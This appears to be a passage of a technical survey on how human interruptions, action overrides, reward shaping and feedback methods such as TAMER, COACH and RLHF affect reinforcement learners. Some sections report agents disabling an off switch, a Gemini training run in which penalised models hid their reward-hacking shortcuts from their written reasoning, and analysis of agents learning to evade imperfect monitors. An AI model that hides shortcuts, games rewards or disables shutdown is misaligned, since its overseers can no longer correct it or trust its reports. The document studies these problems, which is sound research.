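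Because of this mismatch, empirical Sarsa may have nothing to converge to. Langlois and Everitt give an example with three actions. Two end the episode, with rewards of 2 and −2, and the third gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. If the policy is certain to choose the third action, the modification replaces that action with the one that gives −2. An agent that prefers the reward of 2 estimates that taking the third action first would raise its discounted return to 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. But once it always chooses the third action, the modification applies, and the value of that action falls to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. The agent then prefers the reward of 2 again, so no policy is best according to the values estimated while following it.

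### Interrupting an agent without biasing it

The result for Q-learning generalises an earlier one. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how a person can repeatedly interrupt a learning agent without changing what it learns about its task. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns about 0.5 on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors even though the outdoor work is more important.

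Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. The executed policy is

θ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s)

I(s) is the probability that the agent should be interrupted in situation s, π_INT is the policy that takes over, and θ is an upper limit on how often interruptions take effect. An agent is safely interruptible if it learns to act in the way that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

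Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa does not. Their counterexample has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 by moving to the second. There it can earn 1 again, but an interruption forces it to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, always earning 1 is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, more than the 1.8 from staying. If at least half of its visits to the second state end in an interruption, moving there is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa's value estimates include the effect of interruptions, so it learns to stay, while Q-learning still learns to move.

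The remedy is to draw the next action in Sarsa's update from the agent's own policy, even if the person has forced a different one. Orseau and Armstrong call this Safe-Sarsa, which is the same idea as virtual Sarsa. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the analysis to several agents learning at the same time.

All these guarantees require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. Random exploration ordinarily ensures this. With an overseer, however, an ε-greedy agent may keep proposing an action that the environment never executes, as Langlois and Everitt point out. A permanent block on going down from M therefore violates the condition. Q(M,down) keeps its initial value, and the theorems do not rule out that the agent will propose going down forever.

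Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by keeping θ below 1 and letting it rise slowly. Under one of their schedules, an agent that has visited a state n times explores there with probability 1/√n, and an interruption fails with the same probability. The agent falls into the pit only if it picks down at random and the interruption fails, which has a probability of 1/(3n). This adds up to about 2.5 falls in the first 1,000 visits to M and 4.8 in the first million. The proof requires that this total have no upper limit, so an overseer who allows no falls has to give up the guarantee. A few falls may be acceptable if the worst outcome is that the robot gets wet, but this schedule could not meet the standard of zero catastrophes that Saunders and colleagues set for their Atari agents.

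The 2016 paper leaves two other problems open. The first is whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be safely interruptible. The second is how to handle scheduled interruptions. If people always shut the agent down for an hour at 2 a.m., they may want it to prepare, for example by finishing a job first, but an agent that assumes it will never be interrupted again has no reason to prepare.

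### The off switch and the whisky

People do not always want an agent to ignore changes to its actions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents two small tasks that call for opposite responses. In both, the agent moves around a grid, loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching the goal.

In Off-Switch, the short route goes through a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held there for the rest of the episode. It can take a detour to a button that disables the interruptions, but the designers want it to leave the button alone. In Whisky-Gold, a flask of whisky is on the direct route. Drinking it earns 5 points, but afterwards the agent acts randomly 90% of the time and has trouble reaching the gold. The designers want the agent to foresee this effect and walk around the flask.

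Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on slightly modified versions of these tasks. For instance, they made the Whisky-Gold grid smaller and biased the drunk agent's random steps away from the goal.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

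Each algorithm gets one task right and the other wrong because it treats changed actions the same way in both. Q-learning updates the value of the action that was executed, so an interruption lowers the value of standing still in the interruption cell but not the value of walking on to the goal. The short route therefore looks as good as it would without interruptions. In Whisky-Gold, the drunken steps likewise lower only the values of the actions taken. The direct route from the flask to the gold keeps its full value, so the whisky seems to add 5 points with no later loss. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy take into account what happens after the agent enters the interruption cell or drinks the whisky, so they avoid both the cell and the whisky.

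The virtual Sarsa result is less stable than it appears in the table. In Off-Switch, individual runs went back and forth between the two strategies, probably because the step size was fixed.

The difference depends on the algorithm's objective, and in particular on which next action the update uses. Leike and colleagues had explained it by whether the algorithm is on-policy or off-policy, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ends up with the same behaviour as Q-learning.

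The same pattern appears in deep learners, which use neural networks instead of tables. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow, a deep relative of Q-learning, left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, but avoided the whisky when it used Sarsa's update. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to disable the off switch. For Rainbow to succeed in Off-Switch, the researchers had to change their code so that the update used the executed action, *up*, instead of the proposed one, *left*. In Whisky-Gold, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky if its target included the rewards from three real steps instead of one, because its own drunken behaviour then affected the target.

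An engineer can get the right behaviour in both tasks by choosing which action Q-learning credits. If it credits the proposed action after the agent has drunk the whisky, the random steps become part of how the environment responds, and the agent learns to avoid the flask. In Off-Switch, it should still credit the executed action. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the modification depends solely on the current state and the action the agent proposes there. The engineer must also know which changes come from an overseer and which from damage.

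In a third experiment, the overseer's response depended on more of the policy than just the current action. The results again matched the theory, and only the evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward.

### When the agent should learn from an intervention

Ignoring interventions makes sense when they are unrelated to the quality of the agent's actions, as with rain or maintenance. But a person who stops the agent because it has made a mistake gives it useful information. Pronovost and colleagues therefore took the opposite approach to safe interruptibility and trained agents to avoid being stopped, with a reward of −1 for every intervention.

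How much the agent can learn this way depends on which actions the person stops. If the person stops every action except the best one, only the best policy avoids all interventions. If the person in the corridor stops only the move down from M, walking back and forth also avoids all interventions, although from L it is worth 0.9 less than going straight to the goal. Pronovost and colleagues use this kind of gap, the difference in true reward between policies that avoid interventions equally well, to measure how informative the interventions are. The larger the gap, the less the agent can learn about the task from the interventions.

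A penalty also gives the agent a reason to avoid the overseer. In the corridor, the only way to escape the penalty is to stop proposing down, which is what the person wants. In a task with a button that disables oversight, like the one in Off-Switch, the agent could escape the penalty by pressing the button, so the penalty would make the detour to the button more worthwhile.

### Algorithms that adjust the policy directly

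Langlois and Everitt's four objectives do not describe policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. In a small test, the agent had three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the modification favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best action and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to propose mostly the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, split its proposals about evenly between the two better actions and did worst, averaging −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

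*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that when a separate, fixed policy takes over completely in some states, the gradient for those steps is zero because the agent's parameters don't affect the action. Only steps without an intervention change the agent's policy. If a person took over every time the agent reached M, its policy in M would stay the same. The agent may therefore remain unreliable in the states where it most needs help.

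When a program corrects an agent's actions, engineers can treat the program as part of the environment, so that the agent learns about the actions it proposed, or as part of the policy, so that the agent learns about the corrected actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares these designs for programs that move each unsafe action to the nearest safe one, and proves that both have the same best achievable value. If the policy is stochastic and the critic estimates only the values of states, as in A2C, both designs produce identical updates at every step.

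The choice does matter for algorithms with a deterministic policy and a critic that estimates Q-values. Suppose a car may steer by at most 10 degrees. The program executes 10 degrees whether the agent proposes 12 or 40, so both proposals earn the same reward. When the program is part of the environment, an accurate critic assigns them the same value, and the agent gets no signal to move from 40 towards 12. This is the continuous version of the tie between down and right. When the program is part of the policy, the critic receives only safe actions, but the agent still gets no gradient signal to improve, because a small change to an unsafe proposal does not change the executed action.

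The usual remedy in the first design is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, for example 0.01 times the square of the difference. The penalty is then 0.04 for a proposal of 12 degrees and 9 for one of 40 degrees, so the agent has an incentive to move towards the safe range. Markgraf and colleagues found in experiments that the missing signal did more harm when the program was part of the policy. In the other design, an imperfect critic can partly hide the problem because the critic's estimates are not exactly equal for all unsafe proposals. With suitable penalties added to both, the design with the program inside the policy matched or outperformed the other design in a range of tasks.

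## Changing the reward: bonuses, penalties and learned human rewards

A penalty for a blocked or corrected action changes the agent's reward, but it accompanies an override of that action. A person can also teach the agent through the reward alone, by adding to it or replacing it.

People can add an extra amount F to the environment's reward R, so that the agent learns from R + F, or they can replace R entirely, so that it learns only from the reward they supply. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) uses the term "reward shaping" only for adding. An engineer who adds F can still judge the finished policy by R alone, and can ask whether F has changed which policy is best. Replacing R means the engineer needs another standard, such as people's opinion of the finished behaviour.

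### A bonus for walking in circles

Suppose a trainer wants to help the agent in the corridor and adds a bonus of +0.5 for each move from L to M, which is a step in the right direction. Going to the goal is now worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 from L. But the agent can also turn back at M and collect the bonus again. It then earns 0.5 on every second step, and each bonus is worth 0.81 times the one before:

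0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63

The best policy is now to walk back and forth forever, which earns nothing from the environment.

The agent can find this policy with little exploration. With a step size of 1, walking to the goal twice gives it Q(L,right) = 1.4 and Q(M,right) = 1. If it then steps left from M while exploring, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, so Q(M,left) is now higher than Q(M,right) and the agent prefers going left to going to the goal. As it keeps walking back and forth, Q(L,right) rises towards 2.63 and Q(M,left) towards 2.37.

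Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They gave the agent extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting that reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal.

A smaller bonus would have been safe in the corridor. The loop gives a higher return than the goal only if the bonus is above (1 − γ²)/γ, which is about 0.21 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 but only 0.02 when it is 0.99. This limit also depends on the reward at the goal and the number of steps in the loop, so a trainer who does not know the task in detail cannot tell whether a given bonus is small enough.

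### Potentials

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several such failures to the form of the extra reward and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. The extra reward for a step from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back.

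To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, take any run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, and add up the discounted extra rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. This is called a telescoping sum. If the run ends in a terminal state with a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to 0 and the total is again −Φ(s₀).

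The total depends only on where the run starts, so the extra reward shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The same argument applies to a run that starts in any state s with any action a, so shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the optimal Q-value of every action in s, giving Q*(s,a) − Φ(s).

In the corridor, let the potential be 0.5 at M and 0 at L, at the goal and at the pit. Moving from L to M then adds 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 to the reward, and moving from M to L, the goal or the pit adds 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

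| Cell and action | Q* without extra reward | Q* with the +0.5 bonus | Q* with potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, right | 0.9 | 2.63 | 0.9 |
| M, right | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| M, left | 0.81 | 2.37 | 0.31 |
| M, down | −10 | −10 | −10.5 |

With potentials, the best action in M is right, as in the original task, rather than left, as with the bonus. The value of every action in M is 0.5 lower than in the original task. A round trip from L earns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, while the path to the goal earns 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9. The agent still gets extra reward each time it enters M, but the discounted penalty for leaving M cancels it.

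It is easy to forget to set the potential to 0 at the end of an episode, particularly if a program learns the potentials from data. Suppose the program gave the goal a potential of −2. Going right from M would then earn 1 + 0.9 × (−2) − 0.5 = −1.3, while walking back and forth forever would earn −0.5, so the agent would learn never to finish.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of extra reward for moving between states is safe in every task. A bonus of 0.2 is harmless in the corridor only because of the corridor's layout, rewards and discount. A designer who uses potentials does not need to know these.

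Some potentials are still more useful than others. Ng and colleagues describe how to build one from the distance to the goal or from the subgoals the agent has reached. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, which is 0.9 for L and 1 for M. The total reward for an action in M would then be 0 for right, −0.19 for left and −11 for down. The agent could tell which action was best from the immediate reward, without waiting for values to spread backwards from the goal. A designer who knew the true values wouldn't need to train the agent, but a rough guess at them can help it learn faster.

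### Shaping as a first guess

In a small task, an engineer can give the agent the same head start as potential-based shaping without changing the reward, by starting its Q-values at Φ(s) instead of 0. Wiewiora (2011) proved that the agent makes the same updates either way.

Both agents move from L to M, with a step size of 1. The shaped agent gets an extra reward of 0.45 and its Q-values are all 0, so its target is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.45. The ordinary agent gets no extra reward, but its Q-values in M start at 0.5, so its target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. When they move from M into the goal, the shaped agent's estimate becomes 0.5 and the ordinary agent's becomes 1. These estimates differ by 0.5, the potential of M, as the agents' estimates for M did at the start.

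The agents also behave the same way if they choose actions by comparing values within a state, as ε-greedy does, because the offset is the same for every action. A fixed potential therefore acts like an initial guess that experience gradually corrects. The +0.5 bonus has no such equivalent, because the agent collects it on every visit and experience only confirms it. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

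### Extra rewards that change during training

A trainer's view of the task may change as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that potentials can change at every step without changing the best policy, provided that the extra reward is

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where Φₖ is the potential in force at step k. The agent then pays for leaving a state at the same rate at which it was credited for arriving, so the terms still cancel. Suppose Φ(M) is 1 when the agent arrives in M and falls to 0.5 while it is there. The agent gained 0.9 × 1 on arrival and should pay 1 on leaving. If the program charged it only 0.5, the agent would keep 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

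This bookkeeping is harder for the many deep learners that store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. If a program recomputes the extra reward for a stored step using the latest potential for the state the agent reached but the old potential for the state it left, the potentials no longer cancel. Using the latest potential for both states avoids this and gives each update a safe form, but the agent's targets then move whenever the potential changes.

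The potential may also depend on the agent, for instance on its current Q-values or policy. Bahrpeyma argues that the proof then applies only to a much larger task in which each state includes the agent's internal workings. It does not guarantee that the best policy for the original task stays the same.

A live trainer who presses a reward button rarely gives rewards that match any potentials. To match the potentials in the corridor, a trainer who gave the agent 0.45 for reaching M would have to take away 0.5 when it left M, whether it turned back or moved on to the goal. Most people would praise it for moving on to the goal. People also judge the action itself, such as whether a robot put down a cup gently or dropped it, but potentials give the same extra reward for any two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state.

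Wiewiora and colleagues extended potentials to actions in 2003. According to Bahrpeyma, advice based on these potentials stays sound only if it influences the choice of action instead of being part of the reward, which makes it similar to action biasing.

Engineers often do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics relied on plain extra rewards. Several earlier studies had found that potentials speed up learning, but mostly in grid worlds and other small systems. An engineer who sees a robot going in circles can change the bonus and train it again, so the guarantee matters most when such mistakes are expensive or hard to notice.

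Researchers have also found safe forms other than potentials, mainly for bonuses that encourage an agent to visit unfamiliar states. In a scheme by Forbes and colleagues (2024), which Bahrpeyma describes, the program can give any bonus as long as it takes the full amount back before the episode ends. If the agent received a bonus of 0.5 on its first step in the corridor, the program could subtract 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, on the second. A later scheme from the same group uses the agent's value estimates to correct the bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, it kept the benefit of exploration bonuses, while earlier corrections did no better than exploring without a bonus.

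Most of this theory identifies which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but not which ones speed up learning. Laud and DeJong partly addressed the question of speed in 2003. They measured the number of decisions between an action and the first informative reward, and showed that when this number is small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region rather than the size of the whole task. Bahrpeyma considers it an open question how fast an extra reward can change before it destabilises a learner that uses neural networks and stored experience.

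### Approval as a judgement of the action

Knox and Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2009. It ignores the environment's reward and learns only from a trainer's approval. They argued that approval differs in kind from ordinary reward, which reflects only what has just happened, so the agent has to work out which earlier actions deserve credit for it. An attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before approving of it. Approval is therefore more like a Q-value, which already includes expected future reward, and the agent doesn't need to add up the approval it expects later.

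Suppose the trainer in the corridor gives +1 whenever the agent moves right and nothing otherwise. If the agent treats this as an ordinary reward, going to the goal is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and walking back and forth is worth 1/0.19, or about 5.26. A TAMER agent compares only the approval it expects for each action in its current cell. In M it expects 1 for going right and 0 for the other actions, so it goes to the goal.

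At each step, the agent does three things:

1. It collects any feedback, h, that has arrived since the last step.
2. If h is not 0, it compares h with the prediction Ĥ(s,a) for the action the trainer was judging, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.
3. It takes the action with the highest prediction in the current state.

Learning Ĥ is a regression problem, in which a program fits a function to examples of inputs and outputs. For this function, Knox and Stone used a weighted sum of features of the state and action. The agent does not update Ĥ when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied. The predictions can be far from the trainer's real scores without doing harm, as long as they rank the actions correctly.

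Disapproval also makes the agent explore. If the trainer gives −1 for going left from M and the agent corrects half of the error, Ĥ(M,left) falls from 0 to −0.5. The estimates for right and down are still 0, so the agent will try one of them next. Knox and Stone found that this was enough exploration in their experiments, without random actions.

Fast tasks need a correction for the trainer's reaction time. In Knox and Stone's version of mountain car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so it had already taken another action by the time a person pressed a key. They assumed that each key press was equally likely to refer to any moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. Each action's credit was the probability that the press referred to it.

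| Action began (seconds before the key press) | Action ended | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.375 |

The agent combines the features of these four steps in proportion to their credit and predicts the approval for the mixture. It then uses the difference between this prediction and h to correct the model. Some credit goes to the wrong actions, but these errors tend to average out over many key presses.

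Knox and Stone tested TAMER with nine trainers in Tetris and 19 in mountain car, at least a quarter of whom could not program. After the trainers had practised, their Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. A Sarsa agent trained on the game's score cleared about 30 after hundreds of games. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games and learned nothing in the first hundred or more. In mountain car, TAMER was ahead of two carefully tuned Sarsa agents for five episodes before one of them caught up. Because human approval gave agents a fast start but ordinary reward took them much further in Tetris, Knox and Stone looked for ways to combine the two signals, including the action biasing and control sharing methods of 2010.

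### Trainers judge the agent's progress

TAMER works best if a trainer always gives the same score to the same action in the same state. Knox and Stone suspected that people raise their standards as the agent improves, but they had not tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

Online participants had to teach the dog to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, they set a slider from −50, which meant a mild electric shock, to 50, which meant praise and treats. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest safe path.

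The dog did not actually learn. It behaved the same way for two episodes, and then every dog took the alright route in the third. The first step of the third episode was the same for every participant, and the researchers compared how participants rated it.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

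Participants praised the step if it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. The bad dogs' rating differed significantly from the other two ratings, which did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model feedback as an advantage, which is the difference between the value of an action and the value of what the agent currently does:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

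Here V(s) is the return the agent can expect from s under its current policy, and Q(s,a) is what it can expect if it takes a first and then follows that policy. In the corridor, the same action in M can have a positive or a negative advantage, depending on what the agent usually does there:

| Action in M | Agent always goes down | Agent always goes right |
|---|---|---|
| right | +11 | 0 |
| left | +1.9 | −0.19 |
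| down | 0 | −11 |

Turning back deserves some praise when the agent always jumps into the pit, because it is progress, but it is a mistake once the agent reliably goes to the goal. By then, going right no longer earns any praise, which fits earlier observations that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. The right-hand column also contains the rewards that the ideal potential would produce in M.

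The dog experiment supports this model only in part. When an alright dog took its usual route again, the step's advantage was 0, but participants gave it a clearly negative score. They may have been impatient with a dog that did not improve. The result shows that feedback depends on the agent's current behaviour, but not that it equals the advantage.

Such feedback causes problems if an agent treats it as an ordinary reward. When a trainer stops praising good behaviour, that behaviour looks less rewarding, and praising every recovery from a mistake gives the agent a reason to repeat it. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents that treated human feedback as reward often fell into loops like the one in the corridor.

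Their own algorithm is COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It builds on actor-critic learning, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. COACH has no critic and uses the trainer's feedback f instead:

Δθ = α f ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

Here θ are the policy's adjustable parameters, Δθ is the change to them, and ∇π(a|s) is the direction to move them to make action a more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. Dividing by π(a|s) compensates for the agent taking likely actions more often. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to one that no small change can improve.

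The researchers tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They allowed six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, for the trainer's reaction time. Each signal also affected earlier actions, with less effect the further back they were. For a reward of +1 or −1, the effect halved with about every half second further back. For a special reward of +4, it halved with almost every four minutes, so the trainer could use it to praise a whole sequence of actions.

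The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. To teach it to go to a cylinder, the trainer used a method from animal training. The robot first learned to follow a pink ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave it the +4 reward, and afterwards the robot went to the cylinder on its own. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours, but it did not learn to go to the cylinder or to move back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.

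TAMER also forgot behaviors when the trainer praised it less. To test this, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. The model had predicted a large reward, so the small one lowered its estimate of the value of staying still. With COACH, any positive reward makes staying still more likely. The comparison does not show how the algorithms would do with ordinary users, because the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how both worked.

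### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models also use human judgements in place of an environment's reward, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores, so a lead of 2 points corresponds to about 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that get high scores. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), for example, lists human preference data among the material for the model's later training, which also included reinforcement learning.

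The score usually applies to a whole response, so training has to determine which words contributed to it, as it does for an ordinary agent whose only reward is at the goal. Some methods spread the score over the individual words. Bahrpeyma counts the reward model itself as a replacement for the task reward, so the theorem about potentials does not cover it. If people tend to prefer confident answers, the reward model may give high scores to confident but wrong answers, and the language model will learn to write them.

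### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

A penalty can only discourage what the person or program giving it can detect. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that shows what can go wrong. Google had a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task properly, and accidentally applied it to the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer.

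Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during training, but the model did not take fewer of them. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also reports that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

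This was a small run that was not part of any released model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first run. The model could avoid the penalty by solving the tasks properly or by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning, and leaving it out did not lower its score. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

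Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models are unusually good at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Other models might therefore respond less strongly to the same penalty.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the general case of an agent that earns reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule increases the agent's expected reward whenever the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If a violation gains 1 and the penalty is 10, the agent does better by obeying as long as the monitor catches more than one violation in ten. More training can make the agent less safe if it learns to evade the monitor. If only one violation in 20 is caught, each violation earns the agent a net reward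 of 0.5 on average.

Separate training on safety may not solve this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart could learn to follow the rules in only one. Baum also argues that reward can favour self-serving reasoning even if nobody scores it, because it may lead to actions that earn more. Leaving the written reasoning out of the reward, as Google does, removes the direct pressure to hide shortcuts but not this indirect pressure. A better monitor would catch more violations, but the agent would still have a reason to look for violations the monitor misses.

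## How surveys group the methods, and the methods that fit neither group

An engineer can use the same record of a trainer's approval to change the agent's reward or to bias its choice of action. Surveys that sort methods by what the person supplies therefore group them differently from surveys that sort them by what that input changes. Some methods change neither the action nor the reward.

### Where the signal enters

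Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, group methods into four families by the stage at which advice enters the learning process. The agent uses rewards to estimate values, derives a policy from the values, and uses the policy to make each decision. Advice can influence the rewards (reward shaping), the values (value shaping), the policy (policy shaping) or the decision (decision biasing).

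Suppose the agent in the corridor turns left from M and the trainer presses a button that means −1. The step size is 1 and the agent already has the correct value for L. For policy shaping, suppose the agent starts with equal preferences for its three actions.

| Family | What the engineer does with the signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds −1 to the reward for the step | Q(M,left) becomes −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19 |
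| Value shaping | Treats −1 as the value of the action | Q(M,left) becomes −1 |
| Policy shaping | Lowers the preference for left by 1 | The probability of left falls from 33% to 16% |
| Decision biasing | Asks the person for a suggestion instead, such as "go right" | The agent goes right and learns from the +1 at the goal |

The value-shaping row is based on a method that Dorigo and Colombetti used in 1994. They set the discount factor to zero, so feedback alone determined an action's value and later rewards had no effect. Other versions add the human reward model to the agent's Q-values, or accept rules such as "in this situation, the value of this action is at least 1".

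One weakness of mixing approval with Q-values is that Q-values also depend on distance to the goal. Going right is worth 0.9 in L and 1 in M, because M is closer, but a trainer would probably approve of both moves equally. Najar and Chetouani warn that value shaping can therefore run into convergence problems, as reward shaping does.

The surveys' policy-shaping family includes methods that work quite differently. If an engineer switches off action biasing or control sharing, the agent goes back to following its own Q-values. COACH changes the policy's parameters, so its effect remains after the trainer has left. Decision biasing changes nothing inside the agent, which learns only from the results of the suggested action.

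Najar and Chetouani also distinguish between methods that use each signal directly and methods that first fit a model of the trainer. They define advice as something a teacher can communicate without carrying out the task, so takeovers, in which the person controls the robot, count as demonstrations and fall outside their survey. In their scheme, guidance that narrows the agent's choice to a few actions is the closest to blocking.

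*A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) has a broader scope and includes any information from outside the agent's own interactions, such as demonstrations or behaviour learned in an earlier task. This information can enter the agent at three points: the reward update, internal processing and action selection.

Internal processing covers settings such as the learning rate, the discount factor and the amount of exploration. If a person lowers ε from 0.1 to 0.01, a trained agent in the corridor falls into the pit on one in 300 visits to M instead of one in 30, though the person has not changed any reward or vetoed any action. Bignold and colleagues also list changes to the environment, such as starting the agent close to the goal or reducing gravity in a simulator. In the corridor, a person could cover the pit until the agent had learned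 the way.

The surveys also distinguish planned assistance, which the designer provides at a set time, from interactive assistance, which someone gives as the agent works. They separately distinguish systems that keep the advice from those that don't. Both distinctions affect how long the help lasts. In one robot football experiment, a person gave the defenders two rules before training: move towards the ball if it is far away, and do something with it if it is near. The agents consulted these rules throughout, although nobody was still advising them.

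Bahrpeyma instead sorts methods by whether they add to the task reward, replace it, reassign it, or leave it unchanged. Reassigning includes spreading one final score over many steps and changing the goal used to evaluate a stored run. If the corridor agent set out for the goal but ended up in L, the program could store the run as a successful attempt to reach L.

The class of methods that leave the reward unchanged is much larger than the methods that act on the choice of action. It includes those, but also methods that change how the agent calculates its updates or the tasks it trains on.

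### What the person supplies, and when

Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, start from the teacher. A teacher can evaluate behaviour or say what the agent should do, and either kind of feedback can be absolute or relative. For a robot car, the four combinations might be:

| | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | "That turn was good" | "The second turn was better than the first" |
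| Action | "Steer 10 degrees left" | "Steer further left" |

Relative feedback takes less mental effort to give than absolute evaluations, but it carries less information, so the agent may need more of it. When an absolute evaluation is a punishment, it does not indicate which other action the agent should take, and Celemin and colleagues note that a single mistaken punishment can take many further signals to undo.

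In this scheme, COACH belongs with the evaluations because its trainer judges what the agent did. Najar and Chetouani put it under policy shaping because of how the algorithm uses those judgments. An earlier algorithm, also called COACH, learns from relative corrections to actions. Celemin and colleagues add a letter to each name to tell them apart.

*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) groups human involvement by when it happens, in the development, learning, evaluation or deployment phase. A project can return to an earlier phase. The learning phase includes evaluative feedback, action advice, preferences and demonstrations, without separating methods that change actions from those that change the reward. An expert can also forbid certain actions in this phase. During deployment, the developers decide whether to let the agent keep learning, hold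 its policy fixed or retrain it.

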